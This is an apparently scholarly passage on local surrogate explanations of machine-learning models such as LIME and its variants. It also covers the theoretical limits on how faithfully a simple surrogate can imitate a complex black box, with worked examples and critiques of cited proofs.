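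Some methods called local focus on inputs other than those closest to the one being explained. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared six local methods. One, GSLS, finds the nearest input with a different label and draws samples from a ball centred there, so that they straddle the boundary between the labels. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, weights a sample by how many features it shares with the input being explained, but differently from LIME. With ten features, a sample that keeps only one has the same weight as a sample that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. For one person in a census dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Such conflicts are to be expected, since the two methods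 fit their surrogates to different samples with different weights.

### Distances that mix numbers and categories

Loan data contains numbers, such as the credit score, and categories, such as the purpose of the loan. To combine them in one distance, we have to decide how much a mismatch between categories counts. Fossemò and colleagues use the Euclidean formula and enter a difference of 3 whenever two categories don't match. They call the value arbitrary, but they chose it because their learning software needs whole numbers and 3 seemed reasonable given the range of the numerical features.

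The distance assigned to a category mismatch can determine whether the surrogate captures the effect of that category at all. Suppose we rescale the credit score so that one unit is one standard deviation, and a different loan purpose counts as three units. A ball of radius 2 then contains only loans with the same purpose as the input, and with a bandwidth of 1, LIME would give any other loan a weight of at most $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. The surrogate could not show whether the purpose matters, because the purpose hardly varies in the sample. If a mismatch counted as 0.1 instead, the ball would mix loans that the bank may treat very differently. There is no correct value for the mismatch, so the value used should be reported along with the radius.

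Another option is to turn every feature into yes/no indicators and count how many differ. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do this by cutting most numerical features into four ranges with about equal numbers of cases and giving each range its own indicator. Moving a credit score from the lowest range to either the next or the highest changes two indicators. A one-point change across a boundary can therefore count as much as a change of several hundred points, while a change within a range doesn't count at all.

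### Perturbed inputs that could never occur

Indicators also make it easy to generate impossible inputs. Koriche and colleagues sample around the query by flipping each indicator independently, with a probability of 27% at one of their standard settings. Exactly one of a feature's four indicators should be on, but for any given feature this holds in only 40% of the samples. The other samples put the credit score, for example, in several ranges at once or in none. One of their datasets, on Californian housing, has eight numerical features, so fewer than one sample in a thousand describes a possible input.

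Deleting words has a similar effect. In an example from *LIME-LLM* (2026), "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad". The black box still returns a probability for such fragments, and the surrogate has to fit it, even though nothing in the black box's training made that probability sensible. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) tested whether LIME's samples could have come from the same distribution as the training data, and found that they differed significantly. In some cases, fidelity was lower when the difference was larger.

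The obvious remedy is to use more realistic samples. The 2019 study suggests taking real training inputs near the query, but this works only when there are enough of them. The bank in the earlier example had just two high-scoring borrowers in arrears, far too few to fit a surrogate. *LIME-LLM* has a language model write fluent variations of a text, changing some features while keeping the others fixed. For images, *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) uses distance measures modelled on human perception, which carry information about what real pictures look like. With these measures, similar images received more consistent explanations.

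LIME+, from *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), keeps the unrealistic samples but multiplies the black box's probability for each one by a score for how realistic it is. This changes the surrogate's training target. If the black box gives a sample a probability of 90% and the sample's realism score is 0.2, the surrogate learns to predict 18% instead of 90%. Multiplying the sample's weight by the score would reduce its influence without changing its target.

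Realistic samples also have a drawback. If two features always vary together in real data, they also vary together in the samples, and no surrogate fitted to those samples can show which feature the black box uses. Artificial combinations of the two features can separate their effects. An applicant who wants to understand why a loan was refused has little use for samples that describe impossible borrowers, but an engineer looking for flaws in the model may want the region to include them.

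### What LIME's weights measure

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the weights LIME produces when the black box is simple enough that the right answer is known. The paper covers LIME for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into four boxes at the quartiles of the training data. Readable feature $j$ is 1 if a sample falls into the same box as the input being explained on feature $j$, and 0 otherwise.

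Their theorem assumes that the black box is linear,

$$f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b,$$

and that the samples come from a Gaussian distribution in which all features are independent and have the same variance. The weights are $e^{-D^2/2\nu^2}$ with bandwidth $\nu$, and the surrogate has no penalty or limit on its complexity. As the number of samples grows, the surrogate's weight for feature $j$ then approaches a value that we can write as

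$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\big).$$

Here $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ over samples inside the query's box, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average over samples outside it. The paper expresses the same quantity using Gaussian integrals.

The formula follows because regression gives a yes/no feature a weight equal to the difference in average output between the "yes" and "no" samples. With Gaussian samples and these distance weights, the features stay independent after weighting, so the samples inside and outside the box on feature $j$ have the same averages on all other features. Their average outputs therefore differ only by $a_j$ times the difference in their averages on feature $j$.

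The number $a_j$ is the partial derivative of the black box with respect to feature $j$, or how fast the output changes when only that feature changes. LIME's weights are only roughly proportional to these derivatives because each derivative is multiplied by the gap, which depends on where the query lies. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the bandwidth is so large that all samples count equally. The gap is 1.69 if the query is in the top quarter of a feature's values, and 0.43 if it is in the quarter just above the median. If the query is in the top quarter for one feature and just above the median for another, and both have a derivative of 10, their weights are 16.9 and 4.3.

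Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect with ten features and the black box $10x_1 - 10x_2$. LIME gave the first feature a weight of about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although both matter equally. It correctly gave the eight unused features weights near zero. But changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation.

The sign of a weight shows the effect of being in the query's range, not the effect of increasing the feature. For a query in the lowest quarter, the gap is negative, so a feature that raises the output gets a negative weight. A low credit score, for example, gets a negative weight because it lowers the chance of approval, even though a higher score would raise it.

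The surrogate can also be wrong at the query itself. It gives all inputs in the same boxes the same output, which is the black box's output at their average point. A linear model fitted to the original numbers would reproduce this linear black box perfectly, so the boxes cause the entire error. The theorem doesn't cover non-linear black boxes, but in an experiment with a non-linear model of Boston house prices, LIME's weights roughly matched those calculated by applying the formula to the model's estimated derivatives.

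### Surrogates that can bend

If the black box curves sharply near the query, no linear surrogate will fit well, however good the samples are. Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME replaces the linear model with a sum of hinge functions. A hinge is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other, so with a single feature the surrogate is a chain of straight segments like those that approximated $x^2$. HF-LIME also draws its samples from a ball.

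HF-LIME was tested on five datasets at six bandwidths, with a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network as black boxes. For each query, the root mean squared error was measured on 50,000 samples drawn from the neighbourhood. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear model. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling contributed more than the hinges did.

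The gains varied. At the smallest bandwidth on the diabetes data, the error for the random forest fell from 0.072 with LIME to 0.036 with LEMON and 0.009 with HF-LIME. For the neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default bandwidth, HF-LIME had a higher error than LEMON (0.287 against 0.228). Shrestha and colleagues state that sums of hinges are about as readable as linear models, but they compare only the error. A fair test would also count the terms, since adding hinges lowers the error just as adding segments does.

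Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. They fit an ordinary tree to the samples around the query, replace each hard yes/no split with a smooth transition, and adjust all the splits together to reduce the weighted error. They compared the neural tree's $R^2$ with those of a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. Four of the results show how much the best surrogate depends on the data.

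| Data | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The neural tree beat the ordinary tree on all eight datasets and the linear model on seven. On the Californian data, though, an ordinary tree achieves most of the improvement and is much easier to read. Because the neural tree's splits are smooth, an input goes partly down both branches and the prediction mixes several leaves. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that one can follow a path through the tree to get a rule, but a single path gives only part of the reason for the prediction. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs, particularly for the digits.

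### Surrogates that must be right at the query

Koriche and colleagues keep the linear model but require it to match the black box exactly at the query. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The surrogate attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt-to-income ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8. LIME does not guarantee an exact match, as "Not bad" showed.

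They want to know how often a reader would go wrong by treating other inputs with the same surrogate value as similar cases. For a black box with two labels, the *relevance error* is the probability that such an input gets a different label from the query. This is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise the ordinary error of the surrogate on samples around the query and prove that

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1+e^{-c})^k \times \text{fidelity error}.$$

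Here $k$ is the number of features in the surrogate, and $c$ measures how tightly the samples cluster around the query. The fidelity error is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the black box, with the labels coded as −1 and 1.

The proof uses the inputs where the surrogate gives the same value as at the query. That value is the black box's output at the query, so both kinds of error are equal on these inputs. They contribute at most the whole fidelity error. They include all samples that agree with the query on the $k$ chosen features, which have total probability $1/(1+e^{-c})^k$. Dividing the fidelity error by that probability gives the bound.

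With five features and $c = 1$, the factor is 4.8. On a credit approval dataset, the surrogates had a fidelity error of 0.107, so the bound allows a relevance error of up to 0.51, which is no better than random guessing. Clustering the samples more tightly lowers the factor to about 1.3 at $c = 3$, but the explanation then covers fewer inputs.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks on 16 datasets, with ten queries for each setting, and their surrogates had consistently lower relevance errors than LIME's. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, for example 0.181 against 0.203 on speed-dating data, because it did not have to match the network at the query. One of their two algorithms can also prove that its surrogate is the best on the sample, which checks the relative tolerance there, at least among surrogates that match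 the network at the query. The proof requires the search to finish within two minutes, and on the largest datasets it ran out of time.

### An experiment with recipes

Fossemò and colleagues tested both global and local surrogates on the same neural networks. They asked 54 people to each rank 21 of the 100 most popular recipes from an Italian cooking website, in three overlapping groups of ten. Each person's rankings yielded 210 pairs of recipes. The researchers labelled each pair by which recipe the person preferred, or as "uncertain" if the person had contradicted themselves, which happened for about 17% of pairs on average. They trained one network per person on 157 of the 210 pairs. On the remaining pairs, the networks were right 82.72% of the time on average.

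Each surrogate is a logic program that compares two recipes using at most five rules. For example, the rules might penalise dairy products in first courses and reward meat and vegetables. Each rule has a priority, and a lower-priority rule matters only if the higher-priority ones leave the recipes tied. If the recipes are still tied after all the rules, the program outputs "uncertain".

The networks distinguish 36 classes of ingredients, but the surrogates use only 12 broader groups to keep the search manageable. Butter and yogurt both count as dairy, so a surrogate cannot capture any difference in how a network treats them. The comparison covered only the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

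For the global surrogates, they drew random pairs of recipes, labelled them with the network and tested the program on 105 other pairs. They also tried two ways of simplifying the data with principal component analysis, which combines features that vary together into new features called components. The first uses the components only to select 15 of the original features, and the second gives the components themselves to the learner.

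| Features | Training pairs | Fidelity | Rules | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 66.6% | 3.5 | 72 seconds |
| All | 105 | 71.6% | 5.0 | 1.7 hours |
| All | 190 | 65.0% | 5.0 | 6.2 hours |
| 15 selected | 45 | 68.2% | 3.8 | 64 seconds |
| 15 selected | 105 | 73.7% | 4.9 | 16 minutes |
| 15 selected | 190 | 65.8% | 5.0 | 1.9 hours |
| 10 components | 45 | 70.2% | 1.6 | 5 seconds |
| 10 components | 105 | 72.4% | 1.6 | 13 seconds |
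| 10 components | 190 | 69.3% | 1.8 | 25 seconds |

The programs disagree with the networks on at least a quarter of the pairs in every row. Using components saves a lot of time and produces fewer rules, but each component is a weighted mixture of many features, so a program with two rules about components is harder to read than you would expect from the number of rules. Fidelity fell when the training set grew from 105 to 190 pairs. Fossemò and colleagues found that the larger sample happened to resemble the networks' training data less, and suspect that the networks' answers on unfamiliar pairs were less consistent.

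Each local surrogate is a separate program fitted to perturbed versions of one query, which is a pair of recipes. The 100 queries were drawn at random, and the perturbed pairs were made by adding Gaussian noise to the features of both recipes. The results are for 15 selected features and 105 perturbed pairs per query.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
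| Fidelity | 65.8% | 86.1% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Rules | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Run time per query | 16 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |

Other sample sizes gave similar fidelity. With 190 pairs, the run at the highest noise level took too long to complete. The researchers preferred a standard deviation of 0.1, partly because the rules then agreed best with the survey's ingredient ratings. At that setting with 190 pairs, a local program took about 400 seconds. Explaining 105 queries would therefore take nearly 12 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for one global program that covers them all.

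The paper's definition requires measuring the error over a ball, but these fidelity figures come from testing each program only on its query. A fidelity of 98.1% means that the programs gave the network's answer at 98.1% of the queries. It does not measure how well they match the network on the inputs around those queries. A program that always repeated the network's answer to the query would score 100%. With very small noise, the real task is almost as easy, because nearly all the perturbed pairs get the same label.

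The experiment also has no ball to test on, because Gaussian noise can move a recipe any distance and the paper never sets a radius. The paper says that the learner prioritises pairs close to the query, but its formula makes the penalty for getting a pair wrong equal to the pair's distance from the query, which would favour distant pairs.

For 5–10% of the queries, the learner returned a program with no rules, and the researchers left these out because they saw no clear way to test them. But under the paper's own convention, a program with no rules ties every pair and so outputs "uncertain". Empty programs occurred mainly where the network had labelled at least 90% of the perturbed pairs "uncertain", so they may often have been right.

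A test that fits the definition would take little computing time, because the network labels pairs quickly. For each query, one would fix a radius, draw 1,000 new pairs from the ball, and count how often the program and the network disagree. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error would be within about four percentage points of the true error at 95% confidence.

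## How accurate can a surrogate of limited complexity be?

The five-rule programs that imitated the recipe networks disagreed with them on at least a quarter of random pairs. A better search might have found more accurate programs, or perhaps no five-rule program could do much better. Several theorems limit how accurate any surrogate of a given complexity can be, but most concern the hardest black boxes in a large class and are much less informative about ordinary ones.

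### A simpler surrogate must differ somewhere

Rao proves a *complexity gap theorem* for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. If $K(T)$ is smaller than $K(f)$, then $T$ and $f$ give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for $T$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ would be at most $K(T)$. Rao's version requires $K(T)$ to be smaller by some constant, but the proof works without the constant.

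A surrogate with no errors must therefore be at least as complex as the black box. But the theorem guarantees only that a simpler surrogate will disagree with the black box on at least one input. Suppose a model takes 30 yes/no features, which allow about a billion different inputs. It outputs "no" on an easily described 99% of them, and its outputs on the remaining 1% follow no pattern. Describing those patternless outputs takes more than ten million bits. A surrogate that always outputs "no" takes almost no bits to describe, and it is wrong on only about 0.5% of inputs.

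Rao also derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible gap between the black box's output and any other output. For labels the bound is 1, and a single disagreement is enough to produce that error. For real-valued outputs the bound is zero, because they can be arbitrarily close together.

The theorem may imply nothing about a smaller region, because every disagreement could lie outside that region. For the model with 30 features, the surrogate that always answers "no" makes no errors if the distribution covers only inputs from the 99%. This is a counterexample to Rao's claim that a simpler surrogate has an average error above zero even if the distribution leaves out some inputs.

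The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular network. The size of the network's file gives an upper limit on $K(f)$, but the theorem needs a lower limit, and in general we cannot prove one.

### Random black boxes

We can learn about the size of the error by comparing the number of black boxes with the number of simple surrogates. If there are $N$ possible inputs and each output is "yes" or "no", there are $2^N$ possible black boxes but fewer than $2^{k+1}$ surrogates of at most $k$ bits.

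A surrogate has an error of at most 25% on a black box if the two differ on at most $N/4$ inputs. The number of black boxes this close to a given surrogate is at most $2^{H(1/4)N}$, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy, and $H(1/4)$ is about 0.811. Even if no two surrogates were close to the same black box, the share of black boxes with a surrogate this good would be at most

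$$\frac{2^{k+1} \cdot 2^{0.811N}}{2^N} = 2^{\,k+1-0.189N}.$$

Only a tiny fraction of black boxes have a surrogate of at most $k$ bits with an error of 25% or less, unless $k$ is close to $0.189N$ or larger, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs. With 20 yes/no features, $N$ is 1,048,576 and $0.189N$ is about 198,000. For nearly every black box on these inputs, every surrogate of up to 197,000 bits therefore has an error above 25%.

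A surrogate that people could read does far worse. Encoding a tree with 15 splits on these features takes about 122 bits with the same kind of code as before. The count shows that for all but about one in a million black boxes, every such tree disagrees with the black box on at least 49.3% of inputs, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

The same calculation works for other errors. The table compares the resulting sizes with those of a crude surrogate that stores part of the black box's output table and guesses the rest. All sizes are shares of $N$, the number of bits in the full output table.

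| Error allowed | 40% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size that nearly every black box requires | 2.9% | 11.9% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 53.1% | 71.4% |
| Size of the crude surrogate | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

For large $N$, the sizes in the first row are also nearly sufficient. A randomly filled table comes within 25% of a given black box with probability roughly $2^{-0.189N}$. A list of slightly more than $2^{0.189N}$ random tables can therefore contain a close match for every black box, and we can identify each match by its position in the list.

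Rao states a much stronger result, but it cannot be right. Rao claims that, with $N = 2^n$ inputs, a random black box will almost certainly be one for which every surrogate of up to $N - n$ bits, less a constant, has an error of at least 25%. But a surrogate can store any black box's outputs for 60% of the inputs and, for the other 40%, always guess whichever answer is more common among them. The guess is wrong on at most half of that 40%, so the total error is at most 20%. This surrogate needs about $0.6N$ bits, well within Rao's limit.

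The mistake is in the union bound, which adds up the chances that each surrogate is close to the black box. For one fixed surrogate, Rao correctly uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the chance of agreeing with a random black box on at least three quarters of the inputs is at most

$$e^{-N/8} \approx 2^{-0.18N}.$$

Rao then multiplies this by the number of surrogates, up to about $2^{N-n}$, and asserts that the product is below $2^{-n}$ for large $n$. The product is actually about $2^{0.82N-n}$, which is far above 1 and so useless as a bound on a probability. The argument works only for surrogates of up to about $0.18N$ bits, close to the limit from the exact count.

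Even the corrected result doesn't apply to most models people use, because they are far from random. With 100 yes/no features, $0.189N$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{29}$ bits, more than any computer could store. Any real model with this many features is therefore much simpler than a typical function, so it belongs to the tiny minority that the result doesn't cover.

However, low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee a readable surrogate. An encryption routine is a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key, and no small decision tree would predict them.

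### Black boxes whose output changes gradually

Many black boxes give similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes them easier to imitate. Suppose all $d$ features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the black box satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le S \max_i |x_i - z_i|.$$

The slope $S$ limits how much the output can change when no feature changes by more than a given amount. If $S = 1$, changing every feature by up to 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1.

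A simple surrogate for such a black box is a grid. We divide each feature's range into $m$ equal parts, which gives $m^d$ cells, and in each cell the surrogate returns the black box's output at the centre. No feature differs from its value at the centre by more than $1/(2m)$, so the error is at most $S/(2m)$. To keep the worst-case error within $\delta$, we need

$$m \ge \frac{S}{2\delta}, \qquad \text{or about} \qquad \left(\frac{S}{2\delta}\right)^d \text{ cells.}$$

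Halving the tolerance doubles the number of cells for one feature but multiplies it by about 1,000 for ten.

Rao gives a similar argument but measures slope using Euclidean distance. The corner of a cell is then $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ from its centre, so the grid needs about $(S\sqrt{d}/2\delta)^d$ cells. Rao's final formula drops the factor $(\sqrt{d}/2)^d$ as a constant. The factor is constant only when the number of features is fixed, but Rao uses the formula to describe how complexity grows with the number of features. With 100 features, the dropped factor is $5^{100}$.

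The surrogate must also store a value for each cell, for which Rao allows about $\log(S/\delta)$ bits. A slightly finer grid lets us use fewer. If we divide each feature's range into about $S/\delta$ parts and round every stored value to a multiple of $\delta$, the total error is still at most $\delta$, and the values in neighbouring cells differ by at most $\delta$. We can then go through the grid from neighbour to neighbour and record only whether the value goes up, goes down or stays the same, which takes two bits per cell.

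### Some gradual black boxes really are that hard

No other type of surrogate can do much better than a grid on the hardest black boxes. We can show this by dividing the cube into $m^d$ cells again and giving each cell a pyramid-shaped bump or dent. The output is zero at the cell's boundary and rises or falls with slope $S$ to $\pm S/(2m)$ at the centre. Choosing a bump or dent separately for each cell gives $2^{m^d}$ black boxes, all with slope at most $S$.

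Any two of these black boxes differ by $S/m$ at the centre of some cell. If $S/m$ is more than $2\delta$, no surrogate can be within $\delta$ of both, so each black box needs its own surrogate. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ surrogates of at most $k$ bits, so at least one of the black boxes needs a surrogate of at least $m^d$ bits. If we choose $m$ just below $S/(2\delta)$, this lower bound is nearly the same as the grid count.

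For $S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the numbers are as follows.

| Features | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells that always suffice | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion | $10^{20}$ |
| Bits that the hardest black box needs | 9 | 81 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

The growth rate $(S/\delta)^d$ goes back to *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959). The *ε-entropy*, or metric entropy, of a class is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (Lanthaler, 2024) shows that any encoding with accuracy ε for the whole class must use at least that many bits. For functions with slope at most 1, the entropy is at least the number of balls of radius 6ε needed to cover the input space. On the cube,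 this bound has the same growth rate as the one from the bumps and dents, with a smaller constant, but it also applies to infinite-dimensional inputs.

Lanthaler counts bits because the number of weights can be very misleading. With a specially designed activation function, a neural network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. All the information is then in the digits of the weights, so a surrogate with ten weights is simple only if those weights are rounded.

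The bumps and dents also show that accuracy doesn't always improve gradually with complexity. With ten features, $S = 1$ and $m = 9$, a surrogate that always returns zero has a worst-case error of 0.056. To do better, a surrogate has to get the direction right in all 3.5 billion cells. For nearly all of these black boxes, the lowest possible error therefore stays at 0.056 until the surrogate has about 3.5 billion bits, and then drops to zero.

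A theorem of Rao's seems to contradict this, but it doesn't rule out a sudden drop before the error reaches zero. Rao proves that for a black box with bounded slope, each extra bit eventually reduces the error by no more than the previous one did, and takes this as support for choosing the simplest surrogate with an acceptable error. But "eventually" can mean after the error has reached zero, when all further reductions are zero too.

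### Easy black boxes escape the bound

A black box can have a large allowed slope and still be easy to imitate. The slope of $x^2$ between −1 and 1 reaches 4 once we rescale the input to run from 0 to 1. With $\delta = 0.01$, the grid has 200 cells, but eight straight segments reach the same accuracy. If a black box returns a fixed multiple of one feature, a surrogate needs only one weight to match it, however many other features the black box ignores. If a model with 20 features uses only three of them, the grid needs to divide only those three.

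Lanthaler makes the same point about encodings. If we need to encode only one function, we can build it into the decoder and recover it exactly with a one-bit message. The entropy bound applies only to encodings that must work for the whole class of functions.

Rao claims that for every black box with slope at most $S$, the worst-case error of a surrogate with $k$ bits is at least of order $S \cdot 2^{-k/d}$. This is false, because a constant black box satisfies any limit on the slope and a constant surrogate matches it exactly. In the proof, Rao mistakenly treats the slope as a guarantee that the output varies by a certain amount, when it only limits how much the output can vary. Rao also assumes that a short program can return only a limited number of different values, but a program that returns its first input is very short and can return any number between 0 and 1.

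Solving the formula for $k$ gives about $d\log_2(S/\delta)$ bits, so even if the formula were true, complexity would grow only in proportion to the number of features $d$, not exponentially. The evidence for exponential growth comes from the bumps and dents, and it applies only to the hardest black boxes.

A rougher black box also takes a more complex surrogate to approximate. For the smooth function $x^2$, the number of segments grew with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, much more slowly than the grid's $1/\delta$. Clements (1963), in *Entropies of Sets of Functions of Bounded Variation*, cites the case of functions of one input where changing the input by $h$ can change the output by up to $h^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1. Their entropy is of order $(1/\delta)^{1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 10,000, compared with 100 for functions of bounded slope.

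Tolerating rare large errors can help too. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) studies the root-mean-square error for inputs such as independent Gaussian features with a variance of 1. Low-degree polynomials are then accurate enough, and for a fixed accuracy the entropy grows only like a power of the number of features, $d$. But the paper's upper bound for an error of 0.5 grows roughly like $d^{64}$, even though a constant already achieves an error of 1 when the features are Gaussian and the slope is 1. Lanthaler finds that when the inputs are functions, with infinitely many dimensions, the number of bits still grows exponentially as the average error shrinks.

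### Three possibilities for decision trees

These counts fix the number of inputs or the slope. Bressan and colleagues, whose trees may use only a fixed set of questions, instead require accuracy under every distribution of inputs. We might expect a whole range of results, with the necessary depth growing slowly for some black boxes as $\delta$ shrinks and quickly for others. They prove that for the usual kinds of questions there are only three possibilities:

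1. The trees cannot approximate the black box. Under some distribution, their error stays above a fixed level at any depth.
2. The trees can approximate the black box under every distribution, but no limit on the depth that depends only on $\delta$ holds for all of them.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every $\delta$ above zero.

A disk illustrates all three. Suppose the black box outputs "yes" inside a circle of radius 1 and "no" outside. If the tree can split only on the horizontal coordinate, it cannot approximate the disk, for the same reason as in the earlier ball example.

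If each split in the tree can use any straight line, the tree can cut the plane into small pieces that follow the circle. For any one distribution, enough lines will make the error as small as we like. But the distribution can be concentrated in a thin ring around the circle, and a thinner ring requires more lines. A polygon needs 16 sides to separate all points at distance 0.99 from the centre from all those at distance 1.01, and 158 sides for distances of 0.9999 and 1.0001. This is because each line separates the inside from the outside only along a short stretch of the ring, which shrinks as the ring gets thinner. A tree of any fixed depth has a limited number of lines, so it cannot separate the inside from the outside accurately if the ring is thin enough.

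The third possibility is that no inputs fall in a gap around the circle. If the gap runs from distance 1 to 1.1, a regular octagon fits around the disk with its sides and corners in the gap. A tree that tests an input against each of the eight sides matches the black box perfectly under every distribution that leaves the gap empty. If the gap is only 0.01 wide, the polygon needs 23 sides.

### Why nothing lies in between

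The theorem assumes that the set of questions has a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of points that the questions can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way, using one question for each division. For straight lines in the plane it is three, because lines can separate the corners of a triangle in every combination but cannot do this for any set of four points.

The proof starts with a modest standard, such as an error of at most 40%. Assuming the trees can approximate the black box at all, either some fixed depth $D$ meets this standard under every distribution, or no fixed depth does.

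Suppose that for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees up to that depth have an error above 40%. Then, for any proposed limit on the depth needed to reach each error $\delta$, we can build one distribution that violates the limit by mixing these difficult distributions with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A tree with a total error of at most 10% can have an error of at most 40% on the part with weight 1/4. For that part, we choose a distribution on which every tree within the limit for $\delta = 0.1$ has an error above 40%, so none of those trees can reach a total error of 10%. Choosing the other parts in the same way violates the limit at ever smaller values of $\delta$, so this is the second possibility.

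Suppose instead that some depth $D$ is always enough for an error of 40%. Imagine a game in which one player chooses an input from a finite set and the other chooses a tree of depth at most $D$. The minimax theorem implies that there is a way to choose trees at random so that, for each input in the set, the chosen tree is right with a probability of at least 60%. If we draw enough trees this way, their majority vote is right on all of these inputs.

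We can combine $r$ such trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on, and labelling the final leaves by majority vote. The combined tree has depth at most $rD$. Because the VC dimension is finite, $r$ doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs. We then choose the finite set to be a large sample from the distribution we care about. If the sample is large enough, a tree of depth $rD$ that makes no errors on it has an error of at most $\delta$ on the whole distribution. A smaller $\delta$ requires a larger sample but not a deeper tree.

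A tree of the fixed depth may be too deep for anyone to read. By Hoeffding's inequality, the argument needs 346 trees for a majority vote to be right on 1,000 inputs, and if each tree has a depth of three, the combined tree can be 1,038 levels deep. With 20 yes/no features, a tree that tests every feature reproduces any black box exactly at a depth of 20. That depth suffices even for a completely random black box, but the tree can have about a million leaves, one for every possible input.

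Even if a fixed depth is enough for every tolerance, different tolerances may need different trees. In an example from Bressan and colleagues, the inputs are whole numbers, the black box answers "yes" only for 0, and the tree can ask whether a number lies between 1 and $n$, for any $n$. If large numbers are rare enough, a single question with $n = 6$ might give an error below 1%. A smaller error requires a larger $n$, and no finite tree is right for every number.

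If the VC dimension is infinite, the depth in the third possibility may grow as $\delta$ shrinks, but only in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, so each halving of the tolerance adds at most a fixed number of levels. It is not known whether a constant depth would be enough here too. The three possibilities also apply to the graded complexity measures defined earlier, such as circuit size, except that for an infinite VC dimension the complexity may grow like a power of $1/\delta$.

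The second possibility is less of a problem for someone who has to explain one model to one group of users. For a bank, a shallow tree may closely match the model's predictions for its own applicants, even if it would do poorly on other distributions.

### Exact explanations of complex tasks

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that an AI system cannot perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Their result covers systems with random outputs, such as language models, where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system returns output $y$ for input $x$.

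They call an explanation of the system's behaviour on input $x$ completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any precision. Let $\ell(x)$ be the length of this explanation in bits. They measure performance by the log loss, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, for the correct output $y$. It is 1 bit if the system gives the correct output a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is one in a thousand. Finally, $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when given $x$. Averaged over inputs $X$ and correct outputs $Y$, these quantities satisfy

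$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(X) + 2\log_2(\ell(X)+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on neither the system nor the task.

The proof turns the explanation into a program for the correct output. From the explanation, a computer can work out the probabilities of all possible outputs and give each output a code, with shorter codes for more likely outputs. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, needs at most about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + 4$ bits for output $y$. The explanation and this code together reproduce $y$, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest program for $y$, apart from the constant and the logarithmic term, which accounts for marking where the explanation ends.

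The inequality requires a long explanation only if the correct output is complex and the system can still predict it. Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 fair coin flips. The shortest description of a typical result is about 1,000 bits long, but the best possible system also has a log loss of about 1,000 bits, and "each flip is heads with probability one half" explains that system completely. If the task is to output one fixed, patternless string of 1,000 bits, a perfect system has zero log loss, and its explanation needs about 1,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang use such fixed strings to show that the output's complexity can exceed its entropy, the part that no system could predict, by any amount.

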